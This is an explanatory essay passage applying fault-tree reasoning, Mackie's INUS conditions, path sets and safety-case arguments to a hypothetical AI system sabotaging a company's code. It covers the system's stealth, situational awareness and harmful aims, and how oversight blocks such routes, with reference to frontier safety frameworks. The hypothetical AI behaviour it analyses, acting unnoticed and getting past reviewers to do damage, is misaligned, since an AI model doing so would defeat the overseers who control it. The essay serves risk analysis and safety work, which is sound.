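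Like the count of 15 combinations, the list gives no probabilities. Nor can any algorithm recover a route that the analyst left out. Vesely and colleagues often set the bursting tank as an exercise, and the students' most common mistake was to jump from the rupture to the pressure switch, skipping the relay. A computer would expand such a tree without reporting an error, and its list would lack the one event that accounts for 86% of the risk.

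## What each prerequisite contributes: Mackie's INUS conditions

A list of minimal cut sets shows which combinations of prerequisites are enough for sabotage, but it is less clear what it means to call a single prerequisite a cause. The ability to act unnoticed (S), for example, is neither sufficient nor necessary for sabotage. A stealthy system does no damage unless something directs it towards harm, and a system that nobody watches can do damage without stealth. Many ordinary causes are like this, and in 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie gave an exact account of how they relate to their effects.

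### The short circuit and the house fire

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) starts with a house fire that experts conclude was caused by a short circuit. They know that the short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, and that it wasn't sufficient, because the house wouldn't have caught fire without inflammable material nearby, or with an efficient sprinkler in the right spot. On Mackie's account, the experts mean that the short circuit, the inflammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together sufficient for the fire, and that the other conditions would not have produced it without the short circuit. The short circuit was an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that was itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*, and the initials of these four words give the name INUS condition.

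Let A be the short circuit, B the inflammable material and C the lack of a sprinkler. (In Mackie's formulas, the letters have nothing to do with the sabotage example.) ABC, meaning all three together, is a *minimal sufficient condition*, because it is enough for the fire and no smaller part of it is. If DEF and GHI are other minimal sufficient conditions, the ways in which the house can catch fire are:

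ABC or DEF or GHI or …

Mackie assumes that a fire never breaks out unless some sufficient condition for it holds. A complete list is then necessary as well as sufficient: the house catches fire exactly when at least one item on the list holds. To define an INUS condition of a result P, he writes X for whatever accompanies A and Y for all the other minimal sufficient conditions:

A is an INUS condition of P if and only if, for some X and some Y, (AX or Y) is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient for P.

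The word "unnecessary" in the acronym describes the whole combination AX, not A. If A belongs to every minimal sufficient condition, P cannot occur without A, but Mackie still calls A an INUS condition. One of his examples is the yellow fever virus, which is necessary for yellow fever but not sufficient, because it doesn't make immune people ill.

The word "necessary" in the acronym is slightly too strong. Another factor might be able to replace A alongside X, so Mackie requires only that A is not redundant, meaning that X alone would not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) therefore reads the N as "non-redundant".

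### Cut sets in Mackie's terms

Mackie's minimal sufficient conditions are the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, and his full formula joins them all with OR. In a tree with several minimal cut sets, a basic event is an INUS condition if it belongs to at least one of them and needs that set's other members to produce the top event. If it belongs to all of them, it is also necessary for the top event.

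S meets the definition with the following choice of X and Y:

X = K AND W AND (A OR M)

Y = K AND D AND (A OR M)

The formula for sabotage is then equivalent to "(S AND X) OR Y", and neither S nor X is sufficient by itself. S belongs to only two of the four minimal cut sets, so it is an INUS condition but not a necessary one. The ability to carry out long tasks (K) belongs to all four, so it is both. The system's own harmful aim (A) is non-redundant but replaceable, since a person who misdirects the system (M) can take its place in either set that contains it.

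Mackie uses "at least an INUS condition" to include simpler cases, in which the factor is sufficient by itself or there is only one minimal sufficient condition. In the table, Z stands for a second set of accompanying conditions.

| Role of the event | Mackie's formula | Place among the minimal cut sets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| INUS condition only | AX or Y | In some sets, with other events | S in the sabotage tree |
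| INUS condition and necessary | AX or AZ | In every set, with other events | K in the sabotage tree |
| Sufficient only | A or Y | Alone in one of several sets | The faulty relay in the bursting tank |
| Necessary only | AX | In the only set, with other events | The crosswind in Boeing's runway example |
| Necessary and sufficient | A | Alone in the only set | The one basic event of a one-event tree |

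It is safer to claim that K is an INUS condition than that it is necessary. If a single corrupted line of code can do enough damage in a critical program with no backup, the list gains sets without K. K is then no longer necessary, but it is still an INUS condition because {K, A, D} is still a minimal cut set for the other programs. One overlooked route is thus enough to refute a claim of necessity, while K's contribution to the known routes stands. (Whether Necessary Condition Analysis should find INUS conditions as well as necessary ones is disputed.)

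### The causal field

Mackie points out that the question "What causes influenza?" is incomplete. It could mean what distinguishes people who catch influenza from people who don't, or why some people exposed to the virus fall ill while others stay well. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the *causal field*. A cause has to distinguish the cases in the field where the effect occurs from those where it does not, so a feature that all of them share cannot be a cause relative to that field. For example, a dose of radiation may explain why a man has skin cancer now when he did not before, but it cannot explain why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not.

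The role of S in the sabotage example depends on the field in the same way:

| Causal field | Minimal cut sets | Role of S |
|---|---|---|
| All of the system's work | {K, A, S, W}, {K, M, S, W}, {K, A, D}, {K, M, D} | INUS condition only |
| Work that someone effectively watches | {K, A, S, W}, {K, M, S, W} | Necessary |
| Work that nobody effectively watches | {K, A}, {K, M} | None |

"Stealth is necessary for sabotage" is therefore true only where someone effectively watches the work. Two evaluators could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about this claim. Of the 15 combinations that produce sabotage, 12 involve unwatched work, and in six of those the system cannot act unnoticed. A company that finds its system incapable of stealth has ruled out sabotage only in the work it watches, so a claim that stealth is necessary should specify the field it applies to.

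The lack of effective oversight (D) doesn't appear in the last row because it is part of that field. K would also drop out if the company considered only systems it already knows can carry out long tasks. K would still be relevant to sabotage, but it would no longer distinguish one case from another. Mackie regards the choice between counting a feature as a condition and counting it as part of the field as largely arbitrary, provided that nobody treats it as both at once. An analyst can treat the system's permission to change code as either, but must make it a basic event to work out what would happen if the company withdrew it.

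Hardly any condition would be sufficient without a field. Even the short circuit, the inflammable material and the lack of a sprinkler would not lead to a fire if a nuclear explosion destroyed the earth just after the short circuit. Mackie answers that such an explosion falls outside the field in which the experts were looking for a cause. A cut set is likewise sufficient only within a field, because no fault tree lists everything that could interrupt an act of sabotage.

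The field also determines which evidence is relevant. Someone investigating influenza in humans can set aside the fact that a suspected cause does not make rats ill. Likewise, if a system does damage in a trial that nobody watches, that is little evidence that it could get past a reviewer.

### How to learn that a factor contributes

People often know that something is an INUS condition without knowing the rest of the formula. For example, they know that sweets cause tooth decay, but nobody can list everything else that has to be present, or all the other ways teeth decay. Mackie writes such knowledge as (A … or …) and calls it "gappy". He argues that it can be enough to explain an event that has happened, but not to predict one. It is also not enough to rule anything out. Someone who knows only that a harmful aim can contribute to sabotage does not know whether sabotage is possible without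 one, because the second gap stands for the other ways sabotage could happen.

Mackie uses a version of John Stuart Mill's Method of Difference to show how evidence can support a gappy claim. An investigator compares two cases that are alike in every relevant respect except that A is present only in the first. The result P occurs in the first case but not in the second, so no sufficient condition for P is complete in the second. Any sufficient condition that doesn't involve A must also be incomplete in the first, because the cases are otherwise alike. But P occurs there, so the sufficient condition that is complete in the first case must involve A. This makes A at least an INUS condition.

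The argument assumes that P has some necessary and sufficient condition, that this condition consists of factors from a limited range, and that the investigator has not missed a relevant difference. A hidden difference could easily mislead evaluators in the sabotage example. Suppose they run trials 1 and 2 in the table below on the same system and conclude that the lack of oversight contributed to the damage. They then notice that the system had permission to change code only in trial 1, so they run two more trials.

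| Trial | Nobody watches | System may change code | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |

The damage occurs when the system has the permission, whether or not anyone watches. Mackie concludes that this pattern of evidence removes the original reason for believing in the first factor but does not conclusively refute that belief. Here the system may have got past its reviewers in trial 3, and a less stealthy system might do damage only when nobody watches.

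### Backups and double causes

After an incident, people want to know which of its possible causes actually caused it. On Mackie's account, saying that A caused P often involves four claims: A is at least an INUS condition of P, A was present, the other conditions A needed were present, and no set of conditions sufficient for P without A was fully present.

Suppose someone misdirects a capable system that cannot act unnoticed, nobody watches, and the system sabotages the company's code. If the system had no harmful aim, M meets all four requirements. If it had one, both {K, A, D} and {K, M, D} were complete, so neither A nor M meets the last requirement. Mackie compares such cases to a firing squad whose victim dies when two bullets go through his heart at once. People hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, and Mackie thinks the ordinary concept of cause gives no clear answer.

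K and D still count as causes, because they belong to both complete sets. Mackie compares this to a cricketer who keeps wicket and bats well. An injury stops him from batting, and his substitute drops a catch he would have taken. Either one alone would have been enough to lose his team the match, and the injury caused both.

*Preemption* is a different problem, in which one cause acts and a backup would have acted if it hadn't. In an example that Mackie discusses, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they hadn't, the head of their organisation would have sent others. The crime would have happened without Smith and Jones, so the obvious counterfactual test wrongly implies that they didn't cause it. In 1965 Mackie counted their actions as the cause, because only the sufficient condition that included them was complete. According to *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007), Mackie denied this in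 his 1974 book, *The Cement of the Universe*, and allowed only that their actions "produced" the particular event.

Strevens thinks Mackie gave up on his theory too soon. In his example, a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball while the sultan's mother stands ready to throw another if he misses. The prince threw accurately, nothing got in the way and the jar was in the ball's path. Together these facts guarantee that the jar breaks, but without the throw the others would not. Adding the mother's readiness makes the throw redundant, but Mackie's theory requires only one set of true conditions in which the throw is not redundant. If she instead throws just after the prince, the jar is already broken when her ball arrives. The jar was therefore not in her ball's path, so her throw does not count as a cause.

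Strevens admits that one variant requires a change to the theory. The mother resolves to break the jar if it is still intact in ten minutes, and the prince breaks it first. Her resolution guarantees a broken jar within that time, so it qualifies as an INUS condition even though she never throws anything.

Preemption does not affect a fault tree used to rule out sabotage, because the tree is meant to show every route, including those that only a backup would take. It does matter when someone uses the tree to assign blame or choose a remedy. If a second employee would have misdirected the system had the first not done so, the first employee caused the sabotage, but dismissing him beforehand would not have prevented it. An investigator choosing a remedy therefore needs to consider what would have happened anyway. Assigning blame also requires finding out which complete set actually did the damage,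 and the tree does not record that. The same problem arises in law, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts have used a test similar to Mackie's, known as NESS, to decide whether something was a necessary element of a sufficient set of existing conditions.

### Regularities that are not causes

The best-known objection to Mackie's theory concerns factory hooters. At five o'clock, hooters sound in Manchester, and workers in London go home. The Manchester hooters don't cause the Londoners to leave, but Mackie's definition implies that they are at least an INUS condition for it. The argument is as follows:

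1. The Manchester hooters sound.
2. Nothing except the arrival of five o'clock could have set them off, so it is five o'clock.
3. London's own arrangements for stopping work at five are in place, so the Londoners leave.

Together, these conditions are sufficient, and without the hooters they do not show that it is five o'clock. Mackie raised the problem in his later book and concluded that a cause must also have *causal priority* over its effect. Roughly, preventing the cause would prevent the effect, and silencing the Manchester hooters would not keep anyone in London at work. His final definition of priority relies on the cause being settled while the effect is still open, so, as he admitted, it fails if everything is settled in advance. Strevens considers this a fundamental weakness, because people can tell that the hooters are not a cause without first deciding whether the world is deterministic.

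Strevens also describes a trick that turns any event into an INUS condition. For example, a servant sneezes, and later the grand vizier poisons the sultan. The trick takes a set of conditions sufficient for the sultan's death and replaces the poisoning with two other truths: the servant sneezed, and either the servant did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the sultan. Together these imply the poisoning, so the new set is still sufficient, and the sneeze is now a non-redundant part of it.

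He handles the cases of the hooters, the sneeze and the mother's resolution by requiring *causal sufficiency*, which means that each step from the conditions to the effect must correspond to a real causal connection. No such connection runs from Manchester's hooters to London's workers. The theory then takes the basic causal connections as given, so it no longer explains causation in terms of something else.

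Having to take causal connections as given matters to philosophers who want to know what causation is, but an engineer can accept it. A fault tree analyst already does this by drawing a gate, which is a way of asserting that its inputs bring about its output. The hooters example therefore does not undermine the logic of fault trees, but it is one more reason to keep test scores out of the tree, since they are only correlated with a capability.

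The sneeze is even easier to exclude. When the conditions are written as a list of combinations, the new set contains both the sneeze and the poisoning. The poisoning and the other conditions were already sufficient without the sneeze, so absorption deletes the longer set.

Another objection does affect fault trees. *The Cement of the Universe* says that A tends to produce P if A is a non-redundant part of a minimal sufficient condition for P. The course notes *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* test this against an example from the philosopher Peter Geach. A heater alone would warm a room by 25 degrees in an hour, and a cooler alone would cool it by 10, so together they warm it by 15. The cooler is then a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition for a rise of 15 degrees, which absurdly implies that it tends to warm the room. A fault tree with "the temperature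 rises by exactly 15 degrees" as its top event would list the cooler as a contributor. If the top event is a rise of *at least* 15 degrees, the heater alone is enough and the tree would not list the cooler. This is a good reason to define harm by a minimum level rather than an exact amount.

### Coincidence analysis

Other philosophers have tried to solve the hooters problem without taking causal connections as given. Their main idea, from Graßhoff and May in 2001, is to remove redundancies from the list of sufficient conditions as well as from each condition on it. Baumgartner and Falk's *Boolean Difference-Making* illustrates this with a city that has a wind farm and a nuclear plant. The city has power if the wind farm is operating and there is wind, or if the nuclear plant is operating. An alarm sounds if either plant is not operating.

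Eight combinations of these facts are possible, and the city has power in five of them. In one of the five, the wind farm and the nuclear plant are both operating, there is no wind and the alarm is silent. An investigator can drop facts from this description one at a time, as long as the remaining facts still guarantee power. This leaves either "the nuclear plant is operating" or "the alarm is silent". Repeating the procedure for the other four combinations adds "the wind farm is operating and there is wind", making three minimal sufficient conditions.

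A silent alarm guarantees that both plants are operating, so it is a minimal sufficient condition in Mackie's sense, even though it doesn't power a city. The investigator now checks whether the list still covers all five cases if one item is removed. Removing the silent alarm leaves every case covered, because the nuclear plant is operating whenever the alarm is silent. Removing either of the other two items leaves at least one case uncovered, so those two are the real causes.

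This theory underlies *coincidence analysis*, a method for finding causes in data by looking for necessary and sufficient conditions instead of statistical correlations. Baumgartner and Falk developed their version of the theory to give such methods a foundation. Hundreds of studies, mostly in the social sciences, have used an older, related method called Qualitative Comparative Analysis.

The minimal cut sets of the sabotage tree do not need this second round of pruning. When the events in one set occur and no others do, that set is the only complete one, so removing it would leave that case unexplained. This assumes that the basic events can occur in any combination, which is not true in the power example, where the state of the plants determines whether the alarm sounds.

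Mackie acknowledged that if A is at least an INUS condition of P, then P is at least an INUS condition of A, so his formula alone does not show which is the cause. Baumgartner, in *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, replies that an effect with several possible causes does not determine which of them occurred. The nuclear plant's operation guarantees that the city has power, but the city's having power does not show where the electricity came from. This reply works only if each effect has at least two alternative causes. In a fault tree, the analyst has already decided the direction of causation.

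More seriously for a search method, the result depends on which factors the investigators recorded. If they recorded the Manchester hooters but not the time, the hooters could stay on the list. Baumgartner therefore counts a factor as a cause only if it would stay on the list whatever further factors were added, which no finite study can guarantee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this theory also can either define causation in wholly non-causal terms or handle the standard test cases, but not both.

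To apply coincidence analysis to sabotage, evaluators would need records from many trials, including some in which sabotage occurred. They would also have to record every factor that might matter. If they left out the permission to change code, they could identify the lack of oversight as a cause merely because it happened to coincide with that permission.

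## Which negative findings rule a scenario out: path sets and success trees

Minimal cut sets and INUS conditions describe how sabotage could come about. Evaluators who want to rule it out have a different problem. They have a list of prerequisites that turned out to be absent, and they need to know whether the list is long enough. (Whether a failed test really establishes absence is a separate question. Assume here that it does.)

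Absent prerequisites rule out the top event exactly when they include at least one event from every minimal cut set. The top event requires all the events in at least one minimal cut set, so it cannot occur if every set is missing an event. If the absent prerequisites include no event from a particular set, all of that set's events may still be present, and together they are sufficient for the top event.

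Suppose evaluators find that a system has no harmful aim (A), cannot act unnoticed (S) and does not understand its situation (W). These three findings do not rule out {K, M, D}, because a person can still misdirect a capable system where nobody is watching.

A *minimal path set* is a set of basic events whose joint absence guarantees that the top event does not happen, with none to spare. The sabotage tree has four:

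- {K}: the system cannot carry out long tasks.
- {A, M}: the system has no harmful aim, and nobody misdirects it.
- {S, D}: the system cannot act unnoticed, and somebody effectively watches the work.
- {W, D}: the system does not understand its situation, and somebody effectively watches the work.

Negative findings therefore rule out sabotage exactly when they include one of these sets. K is the only prerequisite whose absence is enough by itself. Of the ten pairs without K, only the three listed are enough.

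The word "exactly" is correct only if the basic events can occur in any combination. If the only people able to misdirect the system work under constant supervision, M and D never occur together, and {K, M, D} is impossible. The absence of A and S would then rule out sabotage, although {A, S} contains no minimal path set. In such cases, evaluators who follow the rule will look for more evidence than they need, which is safer than accepting too little.

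### From fault tree to success tree

The path sets come from asking when T does *not* occur. Two laws that bear the name of the logician Augustus De Morgan give the answer. "Not both" means that at least one is missing, so NOT (X AND Y) equals NOT X OR NOT Y. "Neither" means that both are missing, so NOT (X OR Y) equals NOT X AND NOT Y. Applied to every gate, the laws turn the fault tree into a *success tree*, in which each AND has become an OR, each OR has become an AND, and each event has become its opposite:

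- T does not occur (OR)
  - The system carries out no damaging work (OR)
    - Not K: it cannot carry out long tasks
    - Nothing directs it towards harm (AND)
      - Not A: it has no harmful aim of its own
      - Not M: nobody with access misdirects it
  - Somebody stops it in time (AND)
    - Not D: somebody effectively watches that work
    - It does not get past the people who watch (OR)
      - Not S: it cannot act unnoticed
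      - Not W: it does not understand its situation

As a formula, this is:

NOT T = NOT K OR (NOT A AND NOT M) OR ((NOT S OR NOT W) AND NOT D)

Expanding the last part gives one term for each minimal path set:

NOT T = NOT K OR (NOT A AND NOT M) OR (NOT S AND NOT D) OR (NOT W AND NOT D)

Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest "minimal prevention sets" as a more descriptive name for minimal path sets, because each set is a way to prevent the top event. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that any algorithm for minimal cut sets will also find minimal path sets when run on the success tree. However, their instructions contain a mistake for gates that require at least *k* of their *N* inputs. Suppose sabotage gets through when at least two of three reviewers miss it. Stopping it then takes at least two reviewers who catch it. In general, avoiding the fault requires at least *N* − *k* + 1 inputs to be absent.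 Ruijters and Stoelinga give *N* − *k*, which would mean that one reviewer catching the sabotage is enough.

The two trees contain the same information, but Stamatelatos and colleagues advise against starting with the success tree, partly because people agree more easily on what counts as failure. They may disagree about whether an aircraft that flies lower than its designers hoped is a success, but not about whether a crash is a failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues also find that a system usually has fewer ways to fail than to succeed. Three fault trees covered the whole Minuteman missile, whereas an analysis of successes can take several hundred models. This second reason is weaker for a general-purpose AI system, which could do damage in a great many ways.

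### Hitting sets

A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The minimal path sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cut sets. The table shows which event each path set removes from each cut set.

| Minimal path set | {K, A, S, W} | {K, A, D} | {K, M, S, W} | {K, M, D} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {K} | K | K | K | K |
| {A, M} | A | A | M | M |
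| {S, D} | S | D | S | D |
| {W, D} | W | D | W | D |

The two lists can differ greatly in length. The twenty-stage attack with over a million minimal cut sets has twenty minimal path sets, because a defender can stop it by closing both options at any one stage. If attackers instead have twenty separate routes of two steps each, there are twenty minimal cut sets and over a million minimal path sets. Each of those path sets contains twenty events, because the defender has to block one step from every route.

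An analyst can find one minimal path set by starting with all the basic events and going through them one at a time, discarding each event if the rest still hit every minimal cut set. Finding the *smallest* path set, which might need the fewest tests, can be much harder. In 1972 the computer scientist Richard Karp proved that the corresponding yes-or-no question, whether a hitting set of a given size exists, is NP-complete. A tree as small as the sabotage example poses no difficulty.

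Evaluators who have their findings don't need a list of path sets. They can mark the prerequisites they found absent, assume that every other prerequisite is present, and work up the tree. If the top event still occurs, they have not ruled it out. This takes a single pass even through a large tree, but it works only if the tree is coherent. If a capability also helps defenders, for example, assuming that it is present may not be the worst case.

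When the election example is written without brackets, the number of negative findings needed to rule out the disinformation campaign depends on how the formula is read. The usual reading requires at least three. If the formula is read so that AI-generated fakes are necessary, a single finding that there are none can be enough.

### What a failed stealth test is worth

Evaluators who establish only that a system cannot act unnoticed have not ruled out {K, A, D} or {K, M, D}. To do so, they also have to show that somebody effectively watches the work, which is a fact about the company.

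The same is true of every path set except {K}. {A, M} depends on what the company's staff do, and {S, D} and {W, D} depend on how the company supervises the system. So once a system can carry out long tasks, testing the system alone cannot rule out this kind of sabotage. However, the company can change its own circumstances by deciding to watch the work, whereas it cannot simply decide that a system has no harmful aim.

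{S, D} also depends on the lower half of the tree being complete. A person who misdirects the system might hide the damage for it. Including that possibility would add a route that requires neither stealth by the system nor a lack of supervision, so ruling out S and D would no longer be enough.

### Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models, contains a threshold with the same "S AND W" structure. The threshold combines stealth, the ability to circumvent basic oversight, with situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment setting. Google cannot rule out that a model with enough of both would, "absent additional mitigations", significantly undermine human control.

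That definition describes only models that reach the threshold, so it does not imply that harm is impossible below it. Google separately deems the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of its thresholds, because such a model should lack the capabilities that the harmful scenarios require. In path-set terms, the argument is that {S} and {W} are each a path set for a model undermining human control in work under basic oversight.

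Google's claim depends heavily on the causal field. "Absent additional mitigations" makes the claim stronger, since a model without stealth should be safe even if Google adds no further safeguards. But the claim still assumes basic oversight, because otherwise the model would have nothing to circumvent. The sabotage tree needs {S, D}, while Google's claim needs only {S} because it takes the absence of D for granted. A model's failure on a stealth test therefore offers no protection in any part of the company where even basic oversight has lapsed.

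Google derives its main thresholds, the critical capability levels, from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. It defines them as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause that harm. This definition works if there is only one path, or if all the paths share a capability. If the paths require different capabilities, there may be no single set that all of them require. Evaluators then have to find, for each path, a required capability that the model lacks.

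The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment thresholds, including the one for stealth, as exploratory and attached no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Under the 2026 version, Google periodically assesses the risk from a model that reaches the stealth threshold, and may consider the model's tendencies, its capabilities and the defences around it. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. A model may be able to get past basic oversight but not stricter oversight, so S can be true of a system under one oversight regime and false under another.

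Google may also accept the risk if it judges a model very unlikely to have the tendencies needed for serious harm through misalignment. This treats {A} as a path set, which is valid only in a field that excludes people who misdirect the model. Google assesses misuse separately, and considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders at its current thresholds. An evaluator using the sabotage tree would have to combine the two assessments, because the path set there is {A, M}.

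### Inability as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it is not capable enough. They distinguish three kinds of argument:

- *Inability*: the system cannot do X, even without safeguards.
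- *Control*: the system cannot do X, given the existing safeguards.
- *Trustworthiness*: the system could do X but consistently behaves well.

In the sabotage tree, {K} supports an inability argument, and {S, D} and {W, D} support control arguments. {A, M} needs more than a trustworthiness argument, because it also requires people to behave well. Goemans and colleagues chose inability as the simplest and best understood of the three types of argument, and noted that developers were largely relying on it at the time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the same approach more broadly, dividing the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm into a series of capability limits that the system must not cross.

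The cyber template works down from the main claim to test results. Developers first identify risk models, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one, a person without technical expertise attacks critical infrastructure with the system's help. Developers then choose tasks that represent the skills involved, such as hacking exercises, and measure whether the system lets that person perform as well as a more skilled attacker.

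Each risk model is a separate route to harm, so the routes sit under an OR gate, and a path set has to block all of them. Testing every conceivable attack would be impossible, so Goemans and colleagues propose testing the "easiest" risk models, those that demand the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system cannot help with those, they consider another area of high concern unlikely. In path-set terms, a lack of basic skill blocks every minimal cut set, provided that harder attacks always require the easier skills. The inference fails if the system's abilities are uneven, for example if it is poor at the chosen exercises but very good at one specialised kind of attack.

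The infrastructure example also has a gate that could be AND or OR. Goemans and colleagues describe the system as helping with the "discovery and exploitation" of software flaws, then explain this as "discovering or exploiting" them. If an attacker needs help with both, the route is blocked when the system is incapable of just one. If help with one is enough, because the attacker can manage the other or buy it, the developer has to show that the system is incapable of both.

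The inability part of the argument does not cover novel attacks. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for responding to new risks. The path-set claim that the missing skills block every route that matters therefore applies only to conventional attacks. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer cannot effectively take an openly released system offline, because people can copy and redistribute it, so such a system may need more foresight at the start.

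A safety case is close to a success tree, but it aims to show that risk is acceptable, not that harm is impossible. The top event is impossible if every route to it is impossible, but the total risk may be too high even if the risk from each route is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues require a separate claim that the total risk is acceptable.

### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, applies the same reversal to the scenario in which AI destroys humanity. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can fail in two main ways. The table gives the four resulting "survival stories" and the paper's main objection to each.

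| Survival story | What prevents destruction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | Recent progress, and the talent and money going into more |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Every country would have to agree, though each gains from advanced AI |
| Alignment | The goals of powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity | Scarce resources and human attempts at control create conflict |
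| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals | Ever more powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards |

Destruction requires all four protections to fail, so their failures sit under an AND gate in the fault tree. Each protection is a path set with one member, and any one that holds prevents destruction. Cappelen and colleagues observe that someone could treat the premises of a similar argument by the philosopher Dung the same way. This is De Morgan's law again, by which denying a conjunction means denying at least one of its parts.

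They see an advantage in framing the question around survival. An account of how AI destroys humanity can look speculative because so many things have to go wrong. Asking sceptics which survival story they believe makes them defend their own assumptions, which may also be speculative. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but a success tree is logically equivalent to its fault tree, so converting one into the other adds no evidence about which events will happen.

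The scope is also far wider than in a safety case, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and every extremely powerful system that anyone builds. A negative finding about one model is therefore very little evidence of a technical plateau, and one well-behaved system does not establish alignment. A mixed case in which most systems have safe goals and people catch the rest counts as oversight, because oversight only has to deal with systems that have destructive goals.

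A survival story could be true even if a model undermines human control, which is the outcome Google's threshold concerns. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. They don't count a loss of control in which AI systems govern but people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

### Whether inability still holds in late 2026

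For cyberattacks, at least one leading developer no longer relies on inability alone to justify releasing its best model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the two as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An inability argument has to hold even without safeguards. For those tasks, the case for releasing Fable is a control argument because it depends on the safeguards working.

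A year earlier, arguments about loss of control had begun to combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) claimed that the company's model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks and that it lacked consistent dangerous goals. The report also discussed monitoring. On the sabotage tree, the absence of A and S would still leave the cut set {K, M, D}. If the field covers only harm that the model itself initiates, however, {A} is a path set, and weak deception combined with effective monitoring provides another. The second is useful because it can still hold if the first is wrong. But Anthropic lacked high confidence that its tests had revealed the model's full ability to deceive, and it considered whether deception could have distorted the evidence for both claims.

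Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also includes a broad assessment of loss of control and a separate assessment of alignment alongside its capability thresholds. One of its findings is still close to a finding of inability. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components were becoming automated with humans still involved. The relevant threshold depends on whether a model *has been used* to speed up AI progress substantially. Unlike a finding that the model can't do the work, this one may stop being true when people start using the same model differently.

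### An objection from safety engineering

Safety engineers have used safety cases for decades, and some think AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that safety cases for advanced AI focus too much on the moment of deployment, when the developer tests a finished system, finds nothing wrong and concludes that it is safe. In aerospace, they point out, tests are only one part of the argument, because an aircraft's safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout its development.

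The logic of path sets doesn't depend on how a prerequisite came to be absent. If a finished system cannot carry out long tasks, the sabotage scenario is impossible whether or not its developers planned this. The history still matters because it may show whether the prerequisite will still be absent after the next update, and because developers who looked for hazards throughout the process are more likely to have noticed a branch missing from the fault tree.

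Goemans and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They wrote that their template does not guarantee safety, that some of its claims could be false, and that safety cases for more capable systems should also inform decisions on whether to start or continue training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the AI literature mention the rest of a system's life, but consider the discussion too limited.

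Feakins and colleagues' most specific complaint about the cyber template is that it supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument to connect the two. A larger problem is that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which they quote as saying that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Monitoring may reveal a new kind of attack, and a good response may limit the damage, but neither ensures beforehand that any prerequisite of the attack is absent. The evidence could support the weaker claim that the developer will keep the harm from novel attacks within acceptable limits if it notices them early enough.

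Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to keep safety cases but use them from the start, for instance by changing how they train a model to limit its knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. A developer who works this way chooses a path set early and tries to make its members absent, instead of waiting to see which prerequisites the finished model lacks.

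## Prerequisites that come in degrees: Necessary Condition Analysis

A developer who relies on the path set {K} has to show that the system cannot carry out long tasks, but this ability comes in degrees. One system may manage an hour's work, another a day's and another a week's. An analyst has to choose a cut-off for counting K as present or absent. The right cut-off depends on the damage, since deleting one file takes less persistence than corrupting a whole code base and its backups.

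Jan Dul of the Rotterdam School of Management developed Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA), a social science method for finding conditions that an outcome requires but that do not guarantee it. *Analyzing Relationships of Necessity Not Just in Kind But Also in Degree* (Vis and Dul, 2016) distinguishes necessity *in kind*, where Y requires X, from necessity *in degree*, where a given level of Y requires at least a given level of X. An example of the second is the claim that a high level of democracy requires a certain level of economic development.

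### Drawing the ceiling

Suppose evaluators have scored seven systems from 0 to 10 on two measures. X is how well each system carries out long tasks, and Y is how much damage it did in a simulated sabotage exercise. The example uses invented numbers and assumes the scores are accurate.

| System | X (long tasks) | Y (sabotage) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
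| 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 8 |

If the evaluators count K as present at scores of 5 or more and sabotage as successful at scores of 6 or more, K looks necessary, because every system that reached 6 had an X of at least 5. If they lower the cutoff for sabotage to 3 and keep the same systems, K no longer looks necessary, because system 3 reached that cutoff with an X of 4.

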